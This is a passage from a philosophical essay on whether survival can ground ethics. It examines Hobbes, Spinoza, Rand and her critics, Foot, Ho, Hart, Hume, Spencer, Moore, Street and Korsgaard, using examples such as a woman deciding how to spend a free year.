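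Kiefer points out that this result depends on treating death as a state of zero entropy. In a more realistic model, a dying body loses its boundary with its surroundings and breaks down into a more disordered state. An agent that wanted only to maximise entropy should therefore find death attractive. The agent in the model avoids death because the modeller has already divided the world into an agent with a set of actions and an environment they affect. Kiefer thinks that such principles need a constraint that keeps this division in place, and he describes the resulting motive as a "will to live". The theory therefore assumes survival, which it had seemed to derive.

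The principle also has a rather odd implication for the woman. If the boat, the two languages and the neighbour leave her future equally open, she should divide her time at random between them. Her year would be varied, but she might well end it with the boat only half restored and still unable to speak either language.

### Whether a goal can be too broad

A goal broad enough to cover every drive can still be narrow enough to rank lives, although these examples suggest otherwise. Fitness, for instance, covers nearly all of a junco's drives and still ranks its acts. Friston defends the circularity of the free-energy principle by comparing it with natural selection, and says that some people identify fitness with low free energy. Klein objects that existing and being well adapted are different things. A change in the environment that makes an animal sterile ruins its fitness, though the animal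 still exists.

A broad goal faces another difficulty when it has to cover people's considered choices as well as their drives. Suppose two women have the same free year and the same four options. One restores the boat, the other learns Portuguese, and neither is making a mistake. If both are doing what best serves a single goal, then either the boat and Portuguese serve it equally well, or they serve it differently for each woman because the women differ. In the first case, the goal gives neither woman a reason to choose one over the other. In the second, the goal can guide them only in combination with whatever makes them different.

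Enjoyment is a familiar goal of the second kind. "Do what you will enjoy most" can be useful advice, because people can be wrong about what they will enjoy. A weekend on someone else's boat, for example, might show a woman that she would hate a year of sailing. But to follow the advice she needs to know her own tastes, and she can't deduce those from the goal of enjoyment.

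## Ethical theories that make survival the ultimate end

Some philosophers have argued that people ought to pursue their own survival, and have tried to work out from this how people should live. The goal of simply staying alive left the forager fourteen free hours a day, while the goal of living as long as possible ruled out most of what he might do with them. Survival might guide people better than either goal did if it also supports virtues or laws.

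### Hobbes and Spinoza

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) contains the best-known derivation of moral rules from self-preservation. Hobbes defined a law of nature as a rule, discovered by reason, that forbids a man to do what would destroy his life. He argued that people are equal enough for the weakest to kill the strongest, by a trick or with help, so without a government they all have reason to fear one another. He concluded that a man should seek peace wherever he can hope to get it, give up as much freedom as others will give up in return, and keep his agreements.

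He also saw why people who accept these rules might still fight. Suppose that each of two neighbours can keep the peace or raid the other, and that the first man's risk of dying this year is as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Neighbour keeps the peace | Neighbour raids |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps the peace | 2% | 20% |
| He raids | 1% | 10% |

Each man is safer if he raids, whatever his neighbour does. Both therefore raid, and each faces a risk of 10 per cent, when it would be 2 per cent if both kept the peace. Suppose a government hangs raiders, which adds 15 percentage points to the risk of raiding. Keeping the peace is then safer whatever the neighbour does. If the neighbour is peaceful, the risk is 2 per cent for keeping the peace and 16 per cent for raiding. If the neighbour raids, the risks are 20 and 25 per cent. Hobbes accordingly thought that agreements were worth little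 without a power to enforce them.

Hobbes's rules limit how people treat their neighbours. They don't cover how to spend a free year, and he didn't think they should. Where the law sets no rule, he wrote, people may choose their own homes, diets and trades. He also denied that there is any greatest good or final aim of the kind earlier moral philosophers had described.

Baruch Spinoza claimed more broadly in his *Ethics* (1677) that each thing strives, as far as its own power allows, to persist in its being. He reasoned that nothing contains what would destroy it, so a man who kills himself must be giving way to external causes. The octopus that starves while guarding her eggs is a difficult case for this view. Jerome Wodinsky reported in 1977 that when he removed two small glands from brooding octopuses, they abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived much longer. A follower of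 Spinoza could say that the glands are not part of the octopus's essence, but he would have to define that essence without simply excluding whatever kills her.

Spinoza based virtue on this striving. But he thought that a person's being consists above all in her power to understand, so persisting in one's being is not the same as staying alive. He concluded that someone guided entirely by reason wouldn't deceive others even to save her life.

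### Rand's argument from life to value

The Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand (1964) tried to derive a whole code of conduct from the difference between life and death in *The Objectivist Ethics*. (Objectivism is her name for her philosophy.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* notes that even many readers who find her conclusions original think her arguments too often fail to support them. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

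1. A value is something that an agent acts to gain or keep. It must be a value to somebody and for something.
2. An agent can have values only if it faces an alternative that its actions can affect.
3. The fundamental alternative is existence or non-existence, and only living things face it. Matter changes its form but never ceases to exist, whereas an organism that stops sustaining itself dies.
4. Means require an ultimate end, because an endless series of means would lead nowhere.
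5. Life is the only end in itself. An organism's functions all maintain its life, and its life consists of this activity.
6. An organism's own life is therefore its standard of value. Whatever furthers its life is good for it, and whatever threatens its life is bad.
7. Plants and animals pursue their lives automatically. People have to use reason to discover what their lives require, and then choose to do it.

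Rand concludes that rationality is the basic human virtue, and that productiveness and pride go with it. She holds that each person should live for his own sake, without sacrificing himself to others or others to himself.

In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, the philosopher Michael Huemer disputes nearly every step of the argument. Against the third step, he points out that a cloud has to keep absorbing water to go on existing. A defender can reply that a cloud does nothing to obtain the water, so this objection isn't serious.

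The fifth step faces more serious objections. Rand explains that by calling an organism's automatic functions "goal-directed" she means only that they result in its preservation. But Huemer observes that they also result in body heat and copies of the organism's genes, and that a rock rolling downhill gains kinetic energy without having energy as its goal. If natural selection determines which result is the goal, then the goal is fitness rather than survival. Rand also held that simple animals can't act for their own destruction, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that a honeybee can die from stinging.

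The fourth step supports less than Rand needs, because even if every chain of means must end somewhere, different chains can end in different places. A man may take one bus to the dentist to relieve a toothache and another to a concert to hear the music. The fact that every chain must end does not show that he wants relief and music for the sake of the same thing.

Huemer's most important objection is that Rand assumes a person should promote only what is good for himself. Even if she had shown that life is the only thing good for anybody, an altruist could accept this and try to preserve everyone's life. Rand would still need to give a reason why each person should put his own life first.

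### The robot that cannot die

Rand defends the link between value and life by asking readers to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage or change. She thinks the robot could have no values, because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

In *On the Randian Argument* (1971), Robert Nozick asked why such a robot couldn't read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find it convincing and act on its values. Harry Binswanger, an associate of Rand's, replied in a 1977 letter, later published on Check Your Premises, the Ayn Rand Society's blog. He argued that if the robot gathers stones into piles and also leaves footprints, we can't call the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect, because neither makes any difference to the robot.

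But an experimenter can test whether the piles or the footprints are the robot's goal, using the same method that showed whether a rat was pressing a lever to get food. The experimenter scatters the stones and rakes over the footprints. If the robot rebuilds the piles, taking a new route when the old one is blocked, and ignores the footprints, then the piles are its goal in at least one useful sense. Binswanger could still say that the robot has nothing at stake in its piles.

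Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, argues that things matter to a being because it can feel. He imagines one robot that can be destroyed but feels nothing, and another that can't be destroyed but would be very sad if its house burned down. He thinks the second robot has a reason not to burn down its house, but that it isn't clear that anything matters to the first.

He also gives a human example. A patient can pay $5 for an anaesthetic before surgery. The operation will have the same result either way, but without the anaesthetic she will be in agony, though she will suffer no lasting harm. She has a reason to pay even though her survival doesn't depend on it. This is a good counterexample to the claim that all value depends on the alternative of life or death. Binswanger regards pain as a product of the need to survive. He may be right, but that would only explain where pain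 came from, and the patient wants to avoid it even when doing so can no longer help to keep her alive.

### Staying alive and living "qua man"

Suppose, however, that each person's life is his ultimate value. Rand next says that the standard of value is "man's survival *qua* man", or survival as a human being. She means the conditions a rational being needs to survive through his whole lifespan, as opposed to "a merely physical survival". "Man's survival *qua* man" has two possible meanings, and each leads to a different ethics.

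If survival means staying alive by methods suited to human beings, making it the ultimate end supports fairly modest advice. People can't live on grass or hibernate, so they need to think, plan ahead and either work or get others to provide for them. But this doesn't rule out living by theft. Ayn Rand thought it did, because thieves depend on the people who produce what they steal and because force succeeds only briefly. As evidence she offered "any criminal or any dictatorship". But Franco and Mao both ruled for decades and died of illness at 82.

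Nozick considered a more formal argument against living off others, that a rule can't be correct if it works only because other people follow a different one. Binswanger accepted the argument as long as it concerns fundamental principles. The qualification is necessary because a dentist can live by dentistry only if others grow food. Dentists and farmers share the more general principle of producing something to exchange. But a dentist and a thief may share a still more general principle, that of getting an income in the safest available way. Binswanger admitted that one could ask how general a fundamental principle should be. The argument counts against the thief only if we describe his conduct at the right level of generality, and we can't determine that level from his survival.

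Survival *qua* man might instead mean living in the way that is best or most fitting for a human being. This would support a much richer list of virtues and would explain why Rand despised a man who obeys any thug to stay alive. But it needs a standard for deciding which lives are fitting, and Huemer considers three possible sources. If the standard comes from something other than life, life is no longer the only ultimate value. If it comes from literal survival, the man who obeys the thug is doing well as long as he lives. If it comes from survival *qua* man, the definition is circular.

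Moen finds the same ambiguity. A man who tried to live like a snail or a hippopotamus would die, so in one sense he must live as a man. It doesn't follow that one of the lives open to him is better than another. Rand seems to support her standard with the first point and then use the standard to judge some human lives better than others.

Nozick also asked how Rand got from the value of a person's life to the value of his life *qua* man. Binswanger answered that the standard is a tool for people who can't foresee the future. A clairvoyant could choose whatever would most benefit his life. Everyone else needs general principles about what human life requires, just as doctors use general knowledge of human health to treat one patient. But if moral principles work like medical ones, they are less strict than Rand wanted. A doctor who knows that penicillin cures most people of an infection won't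 give it to a patient who is allergic to it. A man with very good evidence that he can steal a fortune safely, and spend it on better medical care, could likewise treat himself as an exception.

### The reply that every hour counts

Binswanger denied that life has any "spare time" in which a person can do as she likes once she has done what she needs to stay alive. In his view, then, even the choice between boats and languages falls within Rand's ethics. A pursuit that does nothing for a person's life uses up energy and resources, and if it takes more than it contributes, it counts against her life.

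The forager example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose an afternoon of whittling uses up a quarter of a unit more than sitting still. The forager can replace it with fifteen minutes of foraging and be exactly as far from death as before. The whittling is a mistake only if he wants the best possible chance of survival. Binswanger compares immoral pursuits with unhealthy ones, which increase the risk of death, and says that whatever opposes the "optimal conditions for survival" is evil. Yet he insists that Rand never spoke of prolonging life. Without some measure such as length or risk, it is hard to see what makes the conditions optimal.

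Salmieri (2026) offers a newer defence in *"Man's Life" as the Standard of Value*. He argues that the phrase means the process by which human beings survive, not a lifestyle that Rand preferred to other equally good ways of staying alive. Reason is essential to that process, in his view, because even a primitive hunter has to work out how to make a weapon. On his account, a trait is a vice only if it drains or distracts from the process. It needn't be likely to kill a person young, just as an organism can live a long time with a disorder.

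This gives survival a clear role in the theory and avoids the circularity. It also makes each virtue depend on a causal claim that could be false. Salmieri gives the example of Rand's sexual ethics, which condemned both promiscuity and homosexuality as harmful. He thinks she was right about the first and wrong about the second, and that deciding such questions takes evidence about how the practices affect people's lives. A critic can ask for similar evidence about honesty and pride. If a proud man and a humble one live equally long and healthy lives, a defender would have to show that humility interfered with the process of survival in some other way.

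Salmieri thinks endlessly many lives could satisfy Rand's standard, with different careers, friends and interests, and he doesn't expect it to determine a person's purposes. He compares choosing among these lives to writing a sonnet for two friends' wedding. The rules of the sonnet and the facts about the couple guide the poet but don't supply the theme, and another poet could write an equally good poem on a different one. This is an appealing picture of how the woman might plan her free year, but she would still have to supply her own purposes. If the boat and Portuguese would both fit into a rational, self-supporting life, Rand's standard gives her no reason to prefer either.

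### The choice to live

Rand didn't think everyone has a duty to survive. In *Causality versus Duty* (1970), she wrote that living is a person's basic choice. If he chooses to live, he can use ethics to work out how, and if he doesn't, "nature will take its course". Her moral rules therefore all have the form "You must do this, if you want to live". Huemer, in the online journal Cato Unbound, took these passages as evidence that by "living" she simply meant not dying.

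If morality binds only those who choose to live, a suicidal terrorist seems able to escape it by choosing death. Moen calls this the problem of subjectivity, and Rand's defenders have tried to solve it in several ways.

Douglas Rasmussen denies that morality depends on the choice to live. He says life is valuable because of what it is, and people choose only whether to act accordingly. Moen replies that this treats a biological fact, that living things maintain themselves, as an obligation.

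Nathaniel Branden argued that anyone who acts without taking life as their standard contradicts themselves, since acting requires being alive. Irfan Khawaja argues similarly, by comparison with the principle of non-contradiction, which a person can't argue against without relying on it. Moen answers both by distinguishing between valuing life to some extent and valuing it above everything else. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the ultimate value, can love life and fear death without contradiction, because the dead have no pleasures.

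Allan Gotthelf claims that the choice to live is neither necessary nor optional. The choice between vanilla and chocolate ice cream is optional because a person's purposes make them equally good, but before he has chosen to live, he has no purposes by which to compare life and death. Moen thinks this uses "optional" too narrowly. A person can ask whether to make life or something else his ultimate goal, and people who choose something else, such as Kantians and utilitarians, don't immediately die.

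Check Your Premises quotes a further reply, that any other ultimate end would lead to death if a person followed it consistently. This is true of some ends, such as dying for a cause as soon as possible, but false of many others, because survival is a useful means to almost anything. Bostrom's agent that wants to count grains of sand, for example, has a reason to survive. The philosopher Eric Mack had pointed out in 1984 that a person could value survival as a means to a life devoted to God, the common good or the environment.

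Moen's own solution is that choosing to live is rational if a person can expect more happiness than unhappiness. He imagines a patient with two healthy years left, who could gain two or three more months from a drug that costs three quarters of her salary and keeps her constantly nauseous. He thinks she should refuse the drug if the poverty and nausea are bad enough. He suggests that life may still be the best standard to follow, because happiness comes from achieving what one values and aiming directly at happiness may fail. Rand herself said that happiness could be the purpose of ethics but not its standard. Moen's account fits our ordinary judgements about sick patients much better than Rand's does, but it doesn't make survival the ultimate end.

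### Good for its kind

Philippa Foot found another way to get a fuller standard in *Natural Goodness* (2001), by starting from the life of a species instead of the survival of an individual. She judged plants and animals by the part a trait plays in development, self-maintenance and reproduction in that species. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but won't join the hunt is defective, even if it is well fed. A bee that finds nectar and doesn't signal where it is has a similar defect.

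Foot thought that moral judgements about people have the same structure. Human beings depend on getting others to do things without forcing them, so they need to trust promises. A person who breaks promises whenever it suits him is defective in something like the way the lazy wolf is. This explains how a virtue can lead to the death of the person who has it. The philosopher Peter Geach had written that people need virtues as bees need stings, although a particular bee may die from using hers. Foot can therefore admire people who chose to die rather than serve the Nazis, whereas their courage looks like an error under a theory of individual survival.

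Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) gives four ends for social animals: survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. A good elephant is well equipped to achieve these ends in the way elephants characteristically do. But people get food, raise children and organise their groups in many ways. Hursthouse thinks the characteristic human way is a rational one, in which people do what they can rightly see they have reason to do.

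This makes the theory much more plausible for people, but it means we can learn less from the species alone. Foot made a similar allowance when she denied that a person who chooses not to have children is defective, though infertility is a defect in a plant or an animal. Human nature seems too broad to settle how the woman with the free year should spend it. People characteristically learn languages, make things and look after the sick. Unless neglecting her neighbour would be callous, she could do any of these without being a defective human being, and she would still need a reason to choose one.

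### A rabbit with wings

In *Survival is the Ultimate End*, Ho (2017) thinks we shouldn't judge how well an animal is doing by the norms of its species. He imagines a rabbit called Mrs. Muff who grows a pair of wings and uses them to find food more quickly. Rabbits don't have wings, so by the norms of her species she has become defective. Ho thinks she is obviously doing better than before.

A defender of Foot could revise the norms for rabbits, or put Mrs. Muff in a new species. Ho answers that either reply supports him, because we first see that the wings are good for her and then adjust the species to fit. The species therefore can't explain why the wings are good for her.

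An older reply comes from the philosopher Michael Thompson, who argues, as Ho (2017) explains in *A Defense of Egoism*, that we can't identify something as an individual living thing without relying on a conception of its kind. Ho answers briefly that readers easily understand the example of Mrs. Muff. But they may do so because they already know a lot about rabbits, including their diet and predators. A biologist who found an unfamiliar animal on the sea floor with two flaps on its back couldn't tell whether they were fins or tumours until she knew more about how such animals live. Ho shows that a living thing can do well while breaking the norms of its species, but we may still need to start from those norms to judge how well it is doing.

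Ho replaces appeals to the species with a single ultimate end, survival, and excludes reproduction and helping others as further ends. He argues that if helping other rabbits were a natural end for the rabbit Mrs. Muff because rabbits regularly do it, an ecologist could add helping the bacteria in her gut, serving the forest and preserving the mountains, since living things stand in regular relations to all of these. He concludes that facts outside a living thing are irrelevant to its ultimate end. An octopus that starves while brooding therefore does badly, even though selection favoured this behaviour. Ho's claim is only normative, and he rejects the view that people in fact always seek their own preservation.

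Ho uses "survival" to mean the process of self-sustenance that underlies any form a living thing takes. This includes growth, not just bare subsistence. The process has no fixed form and no highest point. An oak that people call fully grown could in theory grow new parts and do better still, and it would be better for Mrs. Muff if she could keep growing and live for ever. Ho differs here from Rand, who, as he reads her, thought that a living thing should survive as a member of its kind.

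This view avoids one of Rand's difficulties, because Ho doesn't have to say which fixed way of life is proper to a human being. But it doesn't help anyone choose among ways of life. Learning Portuguese and becoming a skilled boatbuilder are presumably both growth, so if growth is part of survival, "survive, in whatever form" describes either year equally well. To rank them, Ho needs a measure of how well a living thing is sustaining itself. The winged rabbit example offers only one, which is how fast she finds food. Applied to the woman, that measure might favour whichever year does most for her income and health, which brings back maximising survival and its consequences. Ho could include deeper or more interesting kinds of growth, but would then need a reason to prefer them that doesn't come from self-sustenance.

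Ho does allow a more definite idea of survival for groups of similar living things, as a rough practical guide for choosing or for helping others. A vet can use what she knows about rabbits to treat Mrs. Muff. This is sensible, but the guidance comes from facts about rabbits, not from the formless end. In saying that the end has no fixed form, Ho accepts that survival is indeterminate, and he seems right to do so.

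### Hart's minimum

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked less of survival than Rand or Ho did. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he didn't claim that it is the ultimate end of every life. He observed that most people want to go on living most of the time, and that anyone discussing how people should live together may take this for granted, since nobody is designing rules for a suicide club. He then asked which rules a group of such people would need, given five plain facts about them:

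| Fact about people | What it supports |
|---|---|
| They can easily hurt and kill one another | Rules against violence |
| They are roughly equal in strength and intelligence | A system of mutual restraint and compromise |
| Their concern for others is limited | Rules that restrain them, which angels wouldn't need and devils wouldn't obey |
| Food, clothes and shelter are scarce and take work to produce | Some form of property, and rules that make promises binding |
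| Some lack the foresight or self-control to obey | Organised punishment |

Hart called these rules the *minimum content of natural law*. They cover promises as well as property because people who do different kinds of work have to exchange what they make, often at different times. A farmer who hands over his grain in autumn needs to rely on getting the promised plough in spring.

The rules depend on facts that could have been otherwise. If people had shells that nobody could break, they would have much less need for a rule against violence. If they could make food from air and sunlight as plants do, they might need no rules about who may harvest a field. Hart's argument is therefore closer to the forager's calculation of how many hours he must spend finding food than to Rand's attempt to find a standard for everything. Given what people need and can do to one another, they could not live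 together for long under some arrangements.

Even this protects fewer people than it may appear to. Hart admitted that a society can last without extending its rules to everyone in it, as slave-owning societies had done and as South Africa was then doing under apartheid. The system must benefit enough people for them to uphold it and keep down the rest. Appealing to the group's survival therefore doesn't show that slavery is wrong, and someone who wants to condemn it needs another argument, such as one from fairness.

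For the people it does protect, a society still has to decide what counts as property, which promises to enforce and how severely to punish. Hart said only that there must be some form of property, and that individuals needn't be the owners. Under any such system, the woman may not use an axe to drive off a boat's owner. In some societies she could buy the boat and spend her year restoring it, and in others she would have to ask the village.

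## Whether facts about drives give an agent reasons

Hart could assume that people want to go on living because he was asking only which rules such people need. Someone who doubts that she should go on living can't assume this. Even if all her drives existed because they kept her ancestors alive, which is false of some drives, she could accept the biology and still ask why it should matter to her.

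### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that the moral philosophers he had read begin with claims about what is the case, such as that God exists or that people behave in certain ways, and then, without remarking on the change, move to claims about what people ought to do. Hume thought that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these philosophers had to explain how they derived it from claims that don't contain it.

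The same gap separates the explanatory claim about survival from the normative one. We could close it with the premise that people ought to pursue whatever their drives evolved to promote, but that premise already contains an "ought" and needs its own defence. It is also hard to believe. Since selection favours fitness, the premise implies that the woman with the free year ought to have as many surviving descendants as she can, even if this would shorten her life.

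The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley applied the point to evolution in the 1890s. He granted that evolution might explain how people's good and evil tendencies arose, but he thought this gave nobody a better reason to prefer the good ones. Similarly, he thought we may one day learn how the sense of beauty evolved, but that this would not make a landscape look any more or less beautiful.

There are technical exceptions to Hume's gap. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid because a true statement remains true when we add "or" and any other statement. But this kind of inference doesn't give anybody a reason to shoot a New Zealander, or a reason to live.

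A desire to live is also a fact about what is the case, so it does not by itself establish what anyone ought to do. If a woman wants to live and will die unless she eats, most people would say that she ought to eat, and Rand's rules for those who choose to live have this form. But that conclusion also depends on a principle, such as that people should either take the necessary means to their ends or give up the ends. The woman could satisfy this principle either by eating or by ceasing to want to live.

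In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, and Hume thought he didn't need one. Survival may be like this for most people, an end they find they have without having chosen it, as the philosopher David Schmidtz argues. That would explain why they seldom ask for a reason to live, but it doesn't help someone who no longer wants to live.

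### Spencer's measure of life

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer tried to base ethics on evolution in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He ranked conduct by how well an animal's acts suit its ends, and considered an elephant's conduct more evolved than a cod's. A cod swims more or less at random looking for food, and has to spawn a million eggs for two of its young to grow up and spawn. An elephant can smell food far off, break down branches to reach it, fight with its tusks and brush off flies with a bough, and it lives much longer than a cod.

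He saw that length of life wasn't enough. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, but it does far less in any given hour. He therefore proposed multiplying the length of a life by its breadth, meaning roughly how much activity goes on in it. If an oyster lives for 20 years with a breadth of 1, and a cuttlefish for 2 years with a breadth of 15, the totals are 20 and 30, and the cuttlefish has more life. (The figures are invented, since Spencer gave no unit of breadth.)

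Spencer thought conduct is best when it adds to the life of the agent, her children and other people at once, and that it can fully achieve this only in a permanently peaceful society. He claimed that when people call conduct good, they are in fact picking out the more evolved conduct.

Spencer's standard is more attractive than one based only on length of life because it also counts breadth, so it doesn't favour lying on the sofa over working on the boat. It is less useful for choosing between working on the boat and learning Portuguese. If sanding, caulking and varnishing count as three activities, the standard may favour the boat, but if they count as one it may not. To choose a way of counting, we would need to know which differences between activities matter.

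Spencer also admitted that his standard depends on life being worth living. If life brought more misery than happiness, he wrote, we should blame people for prolonging it. He thought optimists and pessimists agreed that a life is good if it contains more pleasure than pain, and disagreed only about whether lives usually do. He therefore valued survival only if it brought happiness, not as an ultimate end.

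### Moore's open question

In the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore criticized Spencer for arguing at length that some conduct is more evolved and then announcing that he had shown it to be better. Darwin's theory doesn't justify this step. If the earth gradually cooled, a creature we consider far lower than ourselves might outlive us through natural selection. It would be fitter only in the sense of being more likely to survive.

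Moore also found Spencer's appeal to pleasure confused. Spencer implied that more evolved conduct is better as long as it produces more life and life contains more pleasure than pain. Suppose one life lasts 80 years with a surplus of 1 unit of pleasure a year, and another lasts 40 years with a surplus of 3. The long life meets Spencer's conditions, but its total surplus is 80 units, while the short life's is 120. The short life is therefore better if pleasure is the only ultimate good. To rank the long life higher, Spencer needed to explain why the amount of life matters apart from the pleasure in it.

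Moore sets out his best-known argument, which applies to any definition of "good", in the chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. Suppose that "good" means "productive of more life". Then asking whether it is good to produce more life would be asking whether producing more life produces more life. But people can seriously wonder about the first question, as a dying patient may when her doctor offers her three more months of constant nausea. Moore concluded that "good" doesn't mean "productive of more life". He thought the same test ruled out "pleasant", "what we desire to desire" and every other definition, and that goodness is therefore simple and indefinable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Henry Sidgwick had already used the argument in passing against Spencer.

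The standard reply to Moore is that a question can seem open even though its answer is yes. A competent English speaker in 1750 knew what "water" meant but not that water is H₂O, so the question of whether it is H₂O would have seemed open. Water is H₂O even though the two terms differ in meaning. *Value naturalists* hold that goodness may likewise be identical with some natural property, whether or not the words have the same meaning. If they are right, Moore has refuted only a definition, and somebody could still discover that being good is the same thing as producing more life.

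Moore's point still holds in part, because such a discovery would need evidence. Chemists broke water down into hydrogen and oxygen and made it again from them. According to Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the naturalists Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink say that the equivalent work in ethics is done by our best moral theory, combined with our best theory of the rest of the world. A naturalist of this kind starts from judgements he is confident about, such as that a father in a famine may do well to give his share of food to his daughter, and looks for a natural property that fits them. The agent's own survival fits that judgement badly, and information about how hunger evolved won't improve the fit.

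Moore's point also applies to reasons for action. A person who learns that goodness is whatever lengthens and broadens life may still ask why she should pursue it, whereas learning that water is H₂O leaves her no further question about whether the stuff in her glass is water. A naturalist can reply that she is now asking about her motives, not about what is good. That may be right, but then the discovery alone hasn't given her the reason she wanted.

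Moore allowed that evolutionary theory might help people find out what they can achieve and how. If human beings evolved to need company, a woman who spent a year alone on a boat could expect to be lonely. That is useful for her to know, provided she already cares about not being lonely.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Even if survival doesn't define goodness, people's drives might be evidence of what is good. Nearly everybody thinks survival is worth having, and we usually believe a claim when many people agree on it. In her paper, Street gives a reason to doubt that this agreement is good evidence. She argues against *realism*, the view that some truths about what is valuable hold independently of what anybody values.

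She begins by claiming that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Most people take the fact that something would help them survive as a reason to do it. A creature that took the same fact as a reason *against* doing it would run off cliffs and seek out its predators, and would leave few descendants. Selection would similarly favour creatures that valued their children and repaid help.

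Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than whole moral judgements. She thinks people's reflective judgements grew out of these tendencies, which chimpanzees seem to share. If people had evolved more like social insects, they might care about their own survival only when it was useful to the community. She concedes that the evolutionary details are speculative, and makes her argument conditional on their being roughly right.

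A realist has to explain how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value. If he says they are unrelated, selection could have led people's values to match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist can't rely on careful reflection to correct these values, because people can assess one value only by relying on others, and selection has influenced those too.

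A realist about value might say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the *tracking account*, and she points out that it is a scientific hypothesis with a simpler rival. According to her *adaptive link account*, valuing survival was useful because it made people respond to danger in ways that kept them alive, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove. We can explain why valuing survival helped without saying whether survival really is valuable, whereas we can't explain why it helped to notice a lion without mentioning the lion, which could have eaten anyone who missed it.

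The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and few realists would call this the perception of a truth. The tendency makes sense if it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. Similarly, nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. A defender of the tracking account can say only that it would be false to think so, whereas Street can say that screaming at purple things would have been useless.

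If she is right, people would value survival whether or not it had independent value, so a strong wish to live is poor evidence that it does. Similarly, a thermometer with 37 °C painted on its dial can't show whether a patient has a fever. The wish to live doesn't show that survival is worthless either.

Realists have answered in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account against its main objections. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's realism doesn't need a tracking account but faces a different version of the dilemma.

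David Enoch proposed a third answer in 2010, which assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection pushed people towards judgements that were often true by pushing them towards judgements that helped them survive, even though nobody perceived their truth. This removes the coincidence without a tracking account, and it may be enough to defend realism. But because it assumes that survival is good, it offers no evidence to someone who doubts that.

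### Reasons that start from what people value

Street concludes that value depends on what people value, not that nothing matters. On one version of this view, people have a reason to do something if they would still judge that they did in *reflective equilibrium*, after testing all their judgements against one another and against the facts. People can therefore be wrong about their reasons. For example, a man who thinks that strangers deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that opinion wouldn't survive comparison with his other beliefs.

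On this view, the evolutionary origin of a value doesn't discredit it. Selection helped give people their first values, and people have to start from these when they reflect. If the woman's wish to live fits with her other values, she has a reason to look after herself.

Street illustrates the difference from realism by applying a theory of Peter Railton's to a woman called Ann. Railton says, roughly, that Ann's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If that includes a long life, then a long life is good for her, but it would stop being good for her if her attitudes changed so much that she would no longer want herself to want it, even when fully informed. A realist could say that it was still good for her, even though no amount of information would make her care about it.

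Pain is the hardest case for Street, since it seems bad whatever anybody thinks about it, and the pain of hunger seems to be reason enough to eat. She replies that part of what makes a sensation painful is that the person minds it. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they still feel the sensation but no longer mind it, and it is hard to see why they would then have a reason to get rid of it. A realist might agree, and say that pain is bad because creatures dislike it, but that this is true whatever anyone *judges* about pain. Street's definition of realism excludes this view, so the disagreement is partly about what "realism" means.

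One difficulty for Street's view is that someone's values could fit together perfectly and still be horrible. Street later accepted that a completely consistent Caligula, who wanted above all to make others suffer, would have reason to torture them. Likewise, if a person's values fitted together and gave no place to her own survival, Street couldn't say that this person was overlooking a reason to live.

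### Korsgaard on endorsing an impulse

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Kant, argues that an impulse becomes a reason to act only if the person who has it endorses it on reflection. A dog that wants a piece of meat simply goes for it, but a person can notice that she wants something and ask whether her desire is a reason to act.

Suppose the woman is hungry while visiting her sick neighbour and sees his dinner on the table. Her hunger makes her want to eat it. She asks whether she could accept a general policy of eating a sick man's food whenever she was hungry, and finds that, as his friend, she couldn't. So her hunger is not a reason to eat his dinner, though it may be a good reason to go home and cook.

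Korsgaard uses the term *practical identity* for a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as friend, mother, Catholic or boatbuilder. She thinks that a person who betrays her deepest identity is no longer who she was, and that this can be as bad as death or worse. Her theory can therefore make sense of a hunger striker who wants food as strongly as anyone but doesn't endorse that desire.

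The difficulty is that endorsement needs a standard too. If the woman tests her hunger against her affection for her neighbour, we can ask what makes affection a reason. If she has to endorse her affection as well, she needs something else to test it against, and so on. If she stops somewhere without a reason, it isn't clear why she couldn't have stopped at hunger. Street's claim that people always assess some values by relying on others creates the same problem for Korsgaard as for the realist.

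Korsgaard tries to end the regress by appealing to humanity. People can give up being friends or boatbuilders, but they need some practical identity to have reasons at all. That need comes from being human, by which she means being an animal that reflects on what to do. So she argues that anyone who acts for a reason must value their own humanity, and that consistency requires them to value other people's.

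This argument is doubtful. A singer needs lungs to sing but needn't value them for their own sake, and someone might similarly need her humanity without valuing it in the way Korsgaard requires. In a reply published with Korsgaard's lectures, G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and endorses the impulses that go with it. Korsgaard has to show that he would give up the code if he reflected for long enough, and it is far from certain that he would.

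Even if she can show this, respect for humanity settles only some questions. It could give the woman a reason not to abandon her neighbour in an emergency. But she could endorse studying either Portuguese or Italian for a year without disrespecting anybody.

### Whether living things follow norms

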